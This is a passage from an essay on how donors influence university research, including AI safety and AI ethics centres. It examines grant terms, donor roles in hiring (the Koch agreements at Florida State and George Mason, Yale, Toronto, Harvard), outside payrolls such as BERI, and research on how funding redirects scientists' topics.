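Now imagine that in the first year a researcher finishes a paper criticising the donor's main product. The director guesses that publishing it would lower the chance of the next payment from 90% to 80% and leave later decisions unchanged. The expected number of instalments becomes

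1 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 3.75.

The paper has an expected cost of about $516,000, enough to pay about three people for a year. The donor has not complained and might even have liked the paper, but the director only has to think a complaint is possible. Asking for another round of checks, or moving a postdoc to a safer project, would then seem like ordinary caution and would leave no record of donor influence.

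The cost falls as the donor makes each payment. After the fourth instalment, the same ten-point drop puts only $150,000 at risk, because one payment remains. A young centre is therefore the most exposed, but the pressure returns if it hopes for a second gift, as an institute with an "initial" grant might well do.

Lütge argued that because the Facebook money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, not permanent professors, the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant and so less afraid of antagonising the company. He was right that a permanent professor would still have to be paid after year five. But hiring temporary staff doesn't protect the institute during the five years if the donor can stop paying after the first. A doctoral student hired in the first year on a three-year contract would still need two more years of funding, from the donor or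 another source.

A university can reduce the pressure by requiring notice before a donor stops payments, or by limiting the right to stop them to listed causes such as fraud. It could also ask for the whole sum at the start. A donor who does not intend to punish criticism loses little by agreeing to such terms, though many will want a way out of a project that fails.

### Open Philanthropy's terms at Oxford and Berkeley

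In its 2018 award to FHI, Open Philanthropy made the part it had not yet committed "conditional on successful hiring". That part was roughly 30% of the £13.4 million maximum, at the July 2018 rate of about $1.31 to the pound. Good Ventures lists slightly lower sums for the same award, and Open Philanthropy had revised the amount five times by January 2021. Open Philanthropy and FHI seem to have treated the award as a budget they could adjust as FHI grew.

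A hiring condition is sensible, since a funder has little reason to pay salaries for empty posts. How much control it gives the funder depends on what "successful" means, which Open Philanthropy did not define in its description. Oxford could choose whom to hire if FHI only had to fill the posts, but the funder could veto appointments if its approval was also required. Either way, Oxford's decisions could delay the money, and its philosophy faculty later froze FHI's hiring.

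Open Philanthropy attached some of its money to particular people. According to Good Ventures, the largest parts of the 2018 package included an education and training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, and an earlier grant helped FHI hire Piers Millett to work on biosecurity. Such a grant can pay for a centre's own choice, but it also lets the funder assess a candidate whom the university would normally assess alone. Open Philanthropy explained that another award was less specific, providing £1.3 million for scholars whom FHI had yet to hire, and that a committee set the sum by combining its members' judgments.

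At Berkeley, Open Philanthropy promised five years of money first, partly because it thought long-term support would help Russell recruit. Its description of the founding grant mentions no hiring condition. The funder named Russell and seven collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, all of whom already had academic posts. It also recorded a forecast about CHAI's future spending and reputation to check its own judgment, and described no payment that depended on the result. The 2021 renewal was again for five years, though Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024.

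Some money for these centres never passed through a university's gift office. Open Philanthropy gave $705,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit, to support its work with CHAI. The grant included a year of support for machine learning researchers the nonprofit itself had hired. FHI received $400,000 for administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity in the effective altruism movement.

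Paying through an outside body can be much quicker, which mattered at Oxford, where the faculty could not process FHI's hiring fast enough. But the university may then have no gift terms to review. The outside body can also employ people who work alongside a centre's academics, and these employees may not have the protections that the university gives its own staff.

Open Philanthropy published far more about its grants than Facebook did about its contract, but its grant descriptions are only summaries. Staff at Berkeley and FHI checked them before publication, so large errors are unlikely, though the agreements could still contain a right to stop funding that nobody thought worth mentioning. Facebook's terms in Munich may look unusually harsh partly because a critic described the contract itself, which is one argument for publishing such agreements in full.

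### Who can enforce the terms?

Once a university has the money, it may break its promises, and American donors can seldom sue, as the Dartmouth golf course case showed. *Robertson v. Princeton* shows what puts a donor in a stronger position. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heir to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million to prepare Princeton graduate students for careers in government, especially in international affairs. She and her husband put the money in a separate foundation. Princeton chose four members of its board and the family chose three.

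Members of the family sued in 2002, claiming that Princeton had spent the money on other things and had sent too few graduates into government. The two sides settled in December 2008, shortly before the trial, so no court decided whether Princeton had broken the terms. Princeton took sole control of the fund, which had grown to about $900 million and still had to support its school of public affairs. The settlement also provided $40 million for the family's legal costs and $50 million for a new foundation to prepare students for government service.

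The Robertsons could fight in court because the founding documents gave them seats on the foundation's board and because they could afford six years of litigation. Few donors have either advantage. A donor who wants continuing influence can get it for much less money by giving one year at a time.

In England, a university that accepts money for a specific purpose must keep it for that purpose. If Oxford took a gift for research on AI safety and spent it on the classics department, that would be a breach of trust. The Attorney General can bring a case on the public's behalf. The Charities Act 2011 also allows the charity itself, its trustees or "any person interested in the charity" to bring one, though they generally need permission from the Charity Commission, the regulator, or a court. A donor does not automatically count as an interested person.

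A donor can specify in the agreement that any remaining money passes to another charity if the university closes the centre or stops the work. If the agreement doesn't cover that case, the usual legal remedy is to redirect the money to a similar charitable purpose, so the university can't normally spend it on whatever it likes. Such a clause gives the donor some protection without any say over the research while it continues.

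The law gives less protection to a centre that has been promised money but not yet received it. In England, a promise to give binds the donor only if the donor makes it in a deed or receives something in return. American courts have been more willing to enforce pledges, particularly when a charity has already spent money relying on them. But a donor who has kept the right to stop paying has not made a firm promise, so if Kreiß described the Munich contract correctly, the university had no secure claim to any payment after the first.

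## Have donors chosen whom universities hire?

The Charles Koch Foundation had a formal role in choosing economists at two American public universities, Florida State and George Mason. Charles Koch is a libertarian and one of the main owners of Koch Industries, an oil, chemicals and paper conglomerate. His foundation pays for teaching and research on free societies, and by 2014 it had given money to almost 300 colleges and universities.

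There seems to be no public case of a donor to a university AI safety centre nominating or rejecting a candidate. The closest case in AI ethics is Facebook's reported power to block the appointment of a new director in Munich. Donors to AI centres have more often found a scholar they admired and paid for that person to build a team.

### How much control can a donor get?

A veto gives a donor the most control. The donor can reject candidates until the department proposes one the donor likes. The donor may rarely need to use the veto, because a department that wants to fill the post will stop proposing people the donor would reject.

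Seats on the selection committee are less powerful than a veto, but more powerful than they look. Suppose that a committee of five chooses by majority vote between a donor's favourite and one other candidate, and that each academic on it is equally likely to prefer either. With five academics, the favourite has a 50% chance. If the donor's representatives hold two of the seats and vote together, the favourite needs only one of the other three votes, and so wins with a probability of

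1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

In practice, committees discuss candidates until they roughly agree, and a department or dean usually has to approve the choice. Even so, a university does little to show that donors lack influence by saying they hold only a minority of the seats.

A donor can also describe the person it wants and leave the search to the university. In 2019 George Mason's law school received $50 million from the estate of Allison and Dorothy Rouse for one or more chairs to "promote the conservative principles of governance, statesmanship, high morals, civil and religious freedom". A hiring committee that takes those terms seriously will not appoint a socialist, even if no representative of the estate sits on it. A chair in AI safety also limits who can be hired, but only by subject, and its holder could conclude that the danger from AI is small.

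Donors interfere least with a university's control over hiring when they fund a named scholar, because the university has usually already hired that person by its own procedures. Such a gift can still change a field more than a donor's veto over the appointment to one chair would. A professor who receives $5 million can hire a group of junior researchers, some of whom will become professors and hire others.

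### Florida State's advisory committee

Before anyone signed an agreement with the Koch Foundation, Bruce Benson, who chaired Florida State's economics department, described its conditions to his colleagues in a 2007 memo. He wrote that the foundation could not tell a university whom to hire, but would use the contract and later monitoring to make sure that new professors fitted "donor intent". He added that the foundation would not pay if the department was unwilling to hire such people. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, published the memo in 2014.

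The 2008 agreement promised $1.5 million for posts in a new programme on political economy and free enterprise. The St. Petersburg Times reported in May 2011 that an advisory committee appointed by the foundation decided which candidates the department could consider for the money. The foundation could also withdraw if it disliked the faculty's choice, or if it judged in its yearly evaluations that the new professors were not meeting the programme's objectives.

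The veto applied only to payment, so the department could still have hired a rejected candidate with its own money. But it had signed the agreement because it lacked money for new posts, at a time when Florida was cutting university budgets, which made that option mostly theoretical.

The agreement attracted little attention for three years, until two Florida State academics, Ray Bellamy and Kent Miller, attacked it in the Tallahassee Democrat. The St. Petersburg Times then published its report. In the first round of hiring, in 2009, the foundation's side had rejected nearly 60% of the names the faculty suggested before both sides agreed on two assistant professors.

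That percentage shows that the committee was more than a courtesy to the donor, but it does not prove that the foundation applied a political test, since any search committee turns down most of the people it considers. A professor who votes against a candidate has to defend the vote to colleagues who know the subject and will live with the result, a duty the foundation's appointees did not have.

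David Rasmussen, the dean responsible for the department, defended the agreement. The two new professors let him offer eight more courses a year, and he thought it would have been irresponsible to refuse. He admitted that some faculty would find the arrangement inconsistent with academic freedom. His argument deserves some weight, because students who can't get into a course are also harmed. But it would justify almost any condition if the donor paid enough.

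The university's president, Eric Barron, defended the hires and asked the faculty senate to examine the agreement. The senate's committee objected to terms that gave outsiders a formal role in hiring and called for changes, but it did not conclude that the department had appointed unqualified people. In 2013 the university and the foundation signed a revised agreement that left hiring to the department's normal procedures. Student critics replied that the foundation could still influence the next appointment without reviewing candidates, because it could stop paying.

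### George Mason's selection committees

George Mason had a longer relationship with Koch, which has supported the university's Mercatus Center for decades. The center studies markets and regulation. Students and activists spent years asking to see the university's gift agreements. In April 2018 the university released agreements from 2003 to 2011 that funded economics professors, many of them connected with Mercatus.

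Some of these agreements gave donors two of the five seats on a selection committee. Donors also had a role in evaluating the professors after they were hired. This role may matter more than the committee seats, because a professor whose salary depends on a donor's yearly opinion has a reason to keep the donor happy long after being hired.

Ángel Cabrera, the university's president, told the faculty that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence" he expected of any gift. He also pointed out that they had not given donors control, since all but the earliest stated that the university would make the final decision on appointments. He promised to keep donors off selection committees in future.

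Both parts of Cabrera's statement can be true, because a university can make the final decision from a shortlist that donors helped to write. The released agreements do not show how often the donors' representatives outvoted or persuaded the academics, or whether they already agreed with them. On a committee of free-market economists, the two groups may have agreed most of the time.

In 2016 the law school received a larger gift, of $30 million, to rename itself after Antonin Scalia, a conservative Supreme Court justice who had just died. The Koch Foundation gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave the rest. Records released in 2018 showed that executives of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, acted for the anonymous donor and could stop the instalments. The gift terms also required the university to notify the donor's side if the dean, Henry Butler,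 left the post. This was weaker than the veto that Facebook reportedly had in Munich, but combined with the power to stop payments, it gave the donor's side a fair amount of influence over what the school did after a dean's departure.

The anonymous donor was reportedly Barre Seid, a Chicago electronics magnate. Kroll, Elliott and Perez (2022), in *How a Billionaire’s “Attack Philanthropy” Secretly Funded Climate Denialism and Right-Wing Causes*, describe his support for an effort to turn an influential law school into a training ground for right-wing judges. A friend and former adviser told them that Seid liked long-odds bets with very large payoffs, and in an email Seid admitted to "anonymity paranoia". A donor may reasonably want anonymity to avoid requests for money, but it makes influence over hiring much harder to detect, because members of a selection committee can't notice that a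 candidate is a donor's favourite if they don't know who the donor is.

A student group, Transparent GMU, sued to get more of the records from the George Mason University Foundation, a private nonprofit that receives and manages gifts for the university. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled for the foundation, holding that it was not a public body under the state's freedom of information law, even though it exists to support a public university.

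Under the ruling, public access to a gift agreement can depend on whether the university has a copy or only its foundation does. The 2018 agreements came out because the university had copies, and Cabrera might never have had to explain them if only the foundation had kept them.

George Mason could change its practice fairly easily because most of the old agreements had expired. Moody reports that the Philanthropy Roundtable wants a donor-protection law. Such a law might make it harder for a university to drop a hiring clause while the gift is still in force. It would protect a donor whose scholarship fund had been spent on something else, but unless its drafters made an exception, it might also protect one who had bought a say in appointments.

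### Does the money widen the range of views?

The Koch Foundation generally replies that scholars propose the programmes, universities make the appointments, and its money gives students ideas they would otherwise seldom meet. After the George Mason release, it said that its newer agreements gave it no role in hiring, and it promised to publish its major university agreements from then on. Professors who had taken the money said they had held their views long before Koch funded them.

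Koch's money very probably did not change the economists' views, since few people become libertarian economists because of a grant. But changing minds was never the main complaint. A donor who helps to choose among candidates can get the views it wants by favouring people who already hold them.

Some evidence supports the argument that donors can widen the range of views in a university. Adam Bonica and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 15% of American law professors were conservative, compared with 35% of American lawyers. If academics prefer to hire people who think as they do, a department's range of views may narrow over time without anyone intending it. An outside donor can pay for a post that the department would not otherwise have created.

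The Koch money at George Mason went to a university already known for free-market economics. James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in 1986 for work on the economics of politics, had taught there for years. More appointments of the same kind strengthened the libertarian school in American economics, but probably did little for the variety of opinion a George Mason student met. Whether the Koch money widened the range of views therefore depends on whether one considers the whole country or only George Mason.

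The argument also does not justify everything the foundation originally obtained. It is a good reason to pay for a professorship in a neglected subject, and perhaps to seek out universities where that subject is missing, but not for the donor to help pick the professor. If the faculty cannot be trusted to judge a libertarian economist fairly, the university could add respected economists from elsewhere, including libertarians, to the committee, and unlike the donor, they would have no payments to withhold.

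Some critics of Koch had a political aim of their own. In 2015, Wall Street Journal columnist Kimberley Strassel accused the campaign UnKoch My Campus of teaching students to undermine any thinking that conflicted with progressive values. A rule barring donors from selection committees avoids most of this dispute because it would apply equally to a union, an environmental charity or a funder of AI safety.

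### Pressure at Yale and Toronto

George Mason University agreed in writing to give donors influence over hiring before the search began. At Yale, a term in an old agreement became important only after a donor became annoyed.

The historian Beverly Gage directed Yale's Brady-Johnson Program in Grand Strategy, which teaches students about statecraft and large political problems. Nicholas Brady, a former Treasury secretary, and Charles Johnson, an investor, had endowed it in 2006. According to the New York Times, Brady complained to Gage after a professor who taught in the programme published an article in November 2020 about protecting the country from another Donald Trump. The donors then pressed Yale to set up a board of visitors. The 2006 agreement had provided for one, but Yale had not created it in the way the donors now wanted. The board would advise on the appointment of the practitioners,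 such as former diplomats, who taught alongside the professors.

Gage objected to the board's role and to the donors' choice of members, who included Henry Kissinger. When Yale went ahead, she announced in September 2021 that she would resign as director. She told the Times that it was hard to teach well while being "second-guessed and undermined and not protected". The history department backed her, and Yale's president, Peter Salovey, apologised for the amount of donor interference she had faced.

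Nobody dismissed Gage, who kept her professorship, and the donors could say that they were only asking Yale to honour its contract. Yale had accepted a clause in 2006 that probably seemed harmless, but fifteen years later it gave two donors a respectable way to pursue a complaint about a colleague's newspaper article. They could not threaten to stop paying for the programme, because the gift was an endowment. However, Johnson had also given Yale $250 million for new student colleges, and the university's leaders may have had future gifts in mind.

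The dispute at the University of Toronto involved no clause. In August 2020 Valentina Azarova, an international lawyer and the unanimous choice of those running the search, accepted an offer to direct the law faculty's International Human Rights Program. David Spiro, a Tax Court judge and alumnus whose extended family had given generously to the university, then raised concerns with university fundraising staff about her work on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. His concerns reached the law school, and shortly afterwards the dean, Edward Iacobucci, called off the appointment.

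Iacobucci denied that the complaint had influenced him and said the obstacle was immigration. Azarova was living abroad and needed permission to work in Canada, and the faculty wanted to fill the post quickly. The programme's whole advisory board resigned in protest.

The university asked Thomas Cromwell, a retired Supreme Court of Canada judge, to review what had happened. In March 2021 Cromwell reported that he would not infer that outside influence had played any part in the decision. Critics, including the Toronto law professor Denise Réaume, disputed his account of the facts, and others questioned the review's scope and raised possible conflicts of interest.

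The Canadian Association of University Teachers was not persuaded either, and in April 2021 it censured the university, asking academics to refuse jobs and speaking invitations there. Organisers cancelled or postponed several events. Within months the university offered Azarova the post again, and she declined. The association then lifted the censure.

Cromwell may have been right about the dean's motive. There was an immigration problem, and two events within days of each other need not be connected. But the second offer suggests that the problem was one of timing, and a faculty keen to hire its first choice might have waited. Iacobucci knew about both the complaint and the visa difficulty when he decided, and no inquiry can establish with much confidence what he would have done if he had known only about the visa difficulty. The university could have avoided this question if its fundraisers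 had refused to pass on the complaint.

Azarova's case also shows that a donor can affect a post without funding it. Neither Spiro nor his family was paying for the directorship, so anyone who looked for donor influence only in the centre's own gift agreements would have found none.

### What is known about AI centres

Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, is the clearest example of funding centred on one scholar. Berkeley had employed Russell since 1986, so the grant did not affect his hiring. It greatly affected how many students and postdocs he could take on, and therefore which junior researchers got a start in the field.

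At Georgetown, Open Philanthropy backed both a new centre, CSET, and its first director, Jason Matheny. Matheny had run the American intelligence agencies' research funding body and had earlier worked at FHI in Oxford. When CSET opened in 2019, Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became its director of strategy. These appointments could mean that the funder placed its own people, but it is at least as likely that few people in 2019 knew both AI and security policy and that most of them had already met.

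Matheny left for the White House early in 2021, and Dewey Murdick succeeded him as director. Open Philanthropy made another large award to CSET that August, which is some evidence that it was not interested only in Matheny. It could still have had a say in who succeeded him, but nothing public suggests that it did.

A donor was much closer to hiring decisions at Cambridge, where Jaan Tallinn helped run CSER in its early days and could have influenced appointments as a colleague would. This kind of influence is more open than a confidential clause, though a junior employee may find it harder to disagree with. CSER's newer professorship, endowed by Carl Feinberg, is better protected from donor influence because Cambridge normally fills its professorships through a board of electors that includes outside experts.

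The most serious public allegation involving a donor to university AI research concerns Harvard, though the scholar involved did not work on AI. Joan Donovan led a project on online misinformation at its Kennedy School and had been working with internal Facebook documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. In December 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, promised Harvard $500 million, largely for an institute on natural and artificial intelligence. The Kennedy School later told Donovan that her project would end, and she left in 2023.

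Donovan alleged that the school had pushed her out to protect its relationship with the company and its founder. Harvard called the claim of donor interference false. It said that its rules required a faculty member to lead such a project, that Donovan was staff, and that it had failed to find a professor to take over. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it had no involvement in her departure.

Harvard did have the rule it cited and, as in Toronto, the timing alone cannot settle the matter. But Facebook aside, Donovan's position was weak because she had no tenure, even though she had raised millions of dollars for her work. The school could close the project without having to show that she had done anything wrong. Most researchers at AI centres are in the same position.

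No donor veto is known at an AI safety centre, but this is only mild evidence that none exists. Florida State's agreement stayed out of the news for three years, and George Mason's for as long as fifteen, even though both were public universities whose records outsiders could request. Most gift agreements for AI centres are unpublished. However, Open Philanthropy has described its grants in far more detail than Koch did at the time, and people who have worked at these centres write about them at length and often critically, so a donor who regularly turned down candidates would have risked exposure.

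### Staff on an outside payroll

Some people who work with university AI centres have never been through a university's hiring process. Andrew Critch, a researcher who also worked at CHAI, founded the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017. Despite its name, BERI is not part of the University of California. It hires people, pays contractors, buys equipment and arranges travel, free of charge, for university groups working on risks to humanity's survival. It has worked with CHAI, FHI and CSER, among others. Tallinn was an important early donor, and Open Philanthropy has also supported it.

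The arrangement exists because universities hire slowly. A group that wants a research engineer normally has to get a post approved and graded, advertise it, form a panel and wait for the personnel office. That can take months, and an engineer with an offer from a technology company is unlikely to wait. Instead, the group can tell BERI what it needs. BERI signs the contract and pays the salary, and the engineer works with the group's academics. The professor may still choose the person, or at least have a strong say. At Oxford, where the philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring, an outside employer was one of the few ways left to add staff.

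The sums are large enough to matter. Open Philanthropy's grant for BERI's work with CHAI came to about $350,000 a year, nearly a third of what CHAI itself received each year from Open Philanthropy's founding grant.

The university loses the power to choose the employee, set the salary or end the contract, but it still controls access to its buildings, computers and students. A dean who thinks a centre is hiring too many people from one social circle can refuse to approve the next university post, but has no vote on BERI's hires. The funder can expand the centre's workforce by supporting an outside nonprofit, whose hiring no academic committee reviews.

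How much this matters depends on the job. Universities routinely bring in outside caterers and software contractors, and no one's academic freedom suffers if BERI pays for a conference organiser. A machine learning engineer who builds what a professor has designed is a slightly harder case. Concern would be strongest if an outside employee chose research questions, supervised students or published under the centre's name, because readers would assume that the university had judged that person fit to do so.

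There is no sign that BERI has used its payroll to impose candidates on anyone. If it did, its service would be of little use to professors, who could return to slower university hiring. BERI's role is more likely to affect who applies. Universities have to advertise posts publicly, while a small nonprofit can hire through people it already knows, and in AI safety many of those people also know the funders. A university could reduce that risk and keep most of the speed by asking outside employers to advertise research posts openly and include someone from beyond the centre in the interviews.

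## Does donor money decide what is studied?

A donor who wants more research on a subject can pay scholars to switch to it or fund those who already study it. The second approach can change what a field studies just by giving some scholars more colleagues and students, though people who worry about donors buying research usually think of the first.

A university can fairly easily guard against donors paying scholars to change what they study. The gift agreement can state that scholars choose their own questions, and a professor who receives an unwelcome instruction can point to that clause. The clause does not stop donors from selecting scholars who already study what the donors favour, because that requires no instruction.

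### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The best estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's funder of medical research. The NIH mainly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for topics it has chosen. Myers used software to compare the text of each call with potential applicants' earlier publications, giving more weight to rare shared terms. He then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on this similarity, the money available and the expected number of competitors.

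Scientists weighed a shift of one standard deviation in their work about as heavily as a fourfold rise in expected funding. Myers illustrates this distance with a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Its possible next projects are a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between one of these projects and the next, which is small enough that an outsider would probably call all of them virology. An earlier version of the paper put the price of such a shift at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

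Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Equipment explains some of this, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory can cost more than $100,000. Scientists also know their own subject best and often prefer it.

The price of getting a researcher to change topic may be lower at many AI centres, since a philosopher who turns from the ethics of war to the ethics of AI needs no new laboratory. There seems to be no comparable estimate for these centres. The price is probably lowest for students, who have not yet specialised. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI came to $1.1 million a year, about the price that an earlier version of Myers's paper gave for getting one medical researcher to change topic slightly. The grant paid for a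 whole centre because Stuart Russell already wanted to study the subject.

Applying for targeted funding may affect what scientists study more than winning it does. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) compares applicants to 21 targeted calls, which a Swedish research foundation ran between 2011 and 2018, with similar scientists who did not apply. It measures how close each scientist's publications came to the wording of the call. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no more than rejected applicants.

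Mancuso and Broström favour the explanation that writing an application gives people ideas and collaborators, so they pursue the topic with or without the grant. But the applicants may have applied because they were already moving towards the topic, which matching can't fully rule out. In that case, the call did little to change what they studied. Even when a grant does redirect someone, the effect may fade. Mancuso and Broström, summarising Myers, note that NIH grant winners at first published close to the call's topic but drifted away after a few years.

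### How a field moves when nobody changes their mind

Imagine a field of ten scholars, three of whom study a donor's favourite subject. The donor pays for two postdocs for each of the three. The other seven scholars get two postdocs between them from other sources. The subject now has 3 + 6 = 9 people, and everything else has 7 + 2 = 9. Its share has risen from 30% to

9 ÷ 18 = 50%.

Nobody has changed their mind, and the seven have lost nothing and even grown a little. But six of the eight postdocs who will soon be looking for permanent jobs work on the donor's subject. If departments choose among them at random, three quarters of the new professors will work on it too.

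Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by industrial selection* uses a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that a company can bias a whole research community without corrupting anyone in it. The scientists in the model are honest but use different methods, some of which are likelier to make a company's drug look good. The company funds scientists who already use those methods. With more money, they run more experiments and publish more, so their results make up a growing share of what other scientists read. Universities reward productive scientists, and newcomers copy the methods of those who succeed. When the company next chooses whom to fund, more of the community already uses the methods that favour its drug.

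The argument depends on scientists using different methods, because otherwise the company would have nobody to favour. It also depends on productivity being rewarded, because otherwise the bias would stay inside the laboratories that the company paid for. The historical example comes from heart medicine, where drug makers supported cardiologists who judged drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, a respectable view at the time. In 1989 a large trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats raised patients' risk of death.

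Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the bias worse. A public agency that funds on merit will look at applicants' publications, and the researchers the company favoured earlier have published the most. Suppose an independent funder adds ten postdocs to the field of ten scholars. The result depends on how it allocates them. If it gives them all to the three largest groups, the donor's subject rises to 19 people out of 28, or 68%. If it gives one to each scholar, the share falls to 12 out of 28, or 43%.

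The model concerns methods that favour one answer. Choosing a subject is less serious, since it leaves the conclusion open. But the same sequence occurred at Oxford, where the European Research Council funded FHI only after private donors had. The public money probably both followed proven quality and expanded work that private donors had chosen.

### Recruiting for AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the AI safety community recruits people while they are still easy to redirect. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and goes to work at a company that builds language models. In their view, four activities have turned several overlapping groups into one community with its own values and ways of deciding what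 is true: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to AI safety through a fund whose grants, they write, extended the community's influence over how outsiders think about AI.

This is fairly good evidence that people are selected as they enter the field, since career advice and prizes can reach them before they have spent ten years on something else. It is weaker evidence about what the money caused. Bankman-Fried's fund dissolved after his company went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". This suggests that the field did not depend on any single donor, though it does not show that money was unimportant, because other donors remained. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth. Fairness researchers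 have their own conferences, fellowships and foundation grants, so without a comparison it is hard to know which of these practices are specific to AI safety and which are common to young fields.

Concern that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people long predates the donors. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of it in 1960, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Donor money allowed more people to work on the question for a living.

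Many of those people have worked outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. A university centre that hires from this ecosystem can follow fair recruitment rules and still end up with candidates whom a few funders had already supported.

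### Technology money and AI ethics at MIT

Rodrigo Ochigame, who described working for 14 months as a graduate researcher under Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made a harsher accusation in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted academic work on "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions on their products. Companies selling facial recognition, for example, can accept voluntary principles or a law requiring tests for bias, but do not want a ban. Ochigame thought most well-funded AI ethics research had accepted the companies' preference for adjusting such products over restricting them.

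The most detailed evidence comes from a dispute over software that helps courts decide whom to jail before trial. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded, was drafting advice to California on such software. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use it at all. One of them complained that the draft treated the matter as a technical problem that better data could solve. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito told David Siegel, a hedge fund billionaire, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed. Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment.

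Nobody in this account orders the researchers to change their subject or their conclusions. Ochigame told Ito that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals should have been enough for the lab to take a bold position. Ito had described Siegel as a potential funder, and Ochigame often saw Ito criticise executives and investors in a friendly way while asking them for money. The hope of future gifts may have restrained the lab more than the terms of the gifts it already had.

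Ochigame's account of the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork is closer to selection, because Microsoft did not need to change what she wanted to study. Dwork was the lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of fairness in algorithms. She told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her, and that her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because the company was building an advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believed her intentions were honest. Microsoft declined to comment.

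The claim about most well-funded research is harder to assess, because Ochigame did not count papers or grants. But Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) have since evaluated the fund at the centre of the article, for its donors and the foundation that managed the money. The Media Lab ran the fund with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It raised $26 million, including $10 million from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and $10 million from Luminate, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The article disclosed that Omidyar also funded The Intercept.

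The grants fit Ochigame's description only in part. The fund supported the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts, which campaigned against government use of face surveillance, and the evaluation lists a ban there among the changes that grantees linked to their work. It also supported the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that won two court rulings against the use of AI to implicate or imprison people. Researchers at MIT and Harvard helped draft a letter urging Massachusetts legislators to investigate pretrial software more thoroughly. Money from technology investors therefore paid for attempts to restrict technology. But advocacy groups received only 5% of the funds, while academic institutions received 80%, and the evaluators had to rely heavily on the grantees' own reports.

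The evaluation also shows how the fund found its grantees, which tells more about selection than the list of successes does.

| How the fund chose | Awards | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the MIT and Harvard centres that ran it | 5 | $14.5m | 62% |
| Grants found through the networks of its director and the two centres | 29 | $8.1m | 35% |
| Open competition | 7 | $0.75m | 3% |

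The fund's leaders wanted to decide quickly and informally, a reasonable aim in a new field. Its first director had previously led Google's global public policy work on AI. A sociologist at a small college who wanted to ban pretrial software and knew nobody at MIT, Harvard or Google could have competed for little except the 3%, and that competition was about AI and the news. The sociologist would have had this difficulty even if nobody disliked their politics. Etulain and colleagues recommended that future funds survey the field before choosing grantees, and perhaps cap the number of grants to any one type of organisation.

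### Does it matter what the donors believe?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have examined the beliefs behind the funding. Their 2024 paper groups seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL. These include effective altruism, transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the far future). On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to why artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace the moral ideas behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

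Their evidence is a history of the thinkers who moved between these movements and the wealthy supporters who funded them. The movements do overlap; Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found a transhumanist association several years before he founded FHI.

But an idea's origins do not show whether it is true, and people whose ideas share the same origins can want opposite things. Some people under the label want to build AGI as soon as possible, while others want to stop anyone from building it. In its summary of the paper, Globaia adds that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views described, and that the claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI. A university centre that studies the dangers of AGI is somewhat removed from that race, even if the same donor has funded both.

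Donors fund work they believe is important. Somebody who thinks that AI could end human history will probably fund work on controlling it before work on biased hiring software. Open Philanthropy said that it counted Russell's focus on the risks of advanced AI in his favour. It is not improper for donors to have priorities, but a small field may have only a few large donors, and when they share a view of the future, scholars with another view have few places to apply for funding.

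### The case for funding what others neglected

The donors' defenders can reply that public funders had left a gap, as CSER's failed application for European funding suggests. Peer reviewers also influence which subjects are funded, usually favouring those that already have reviewers.

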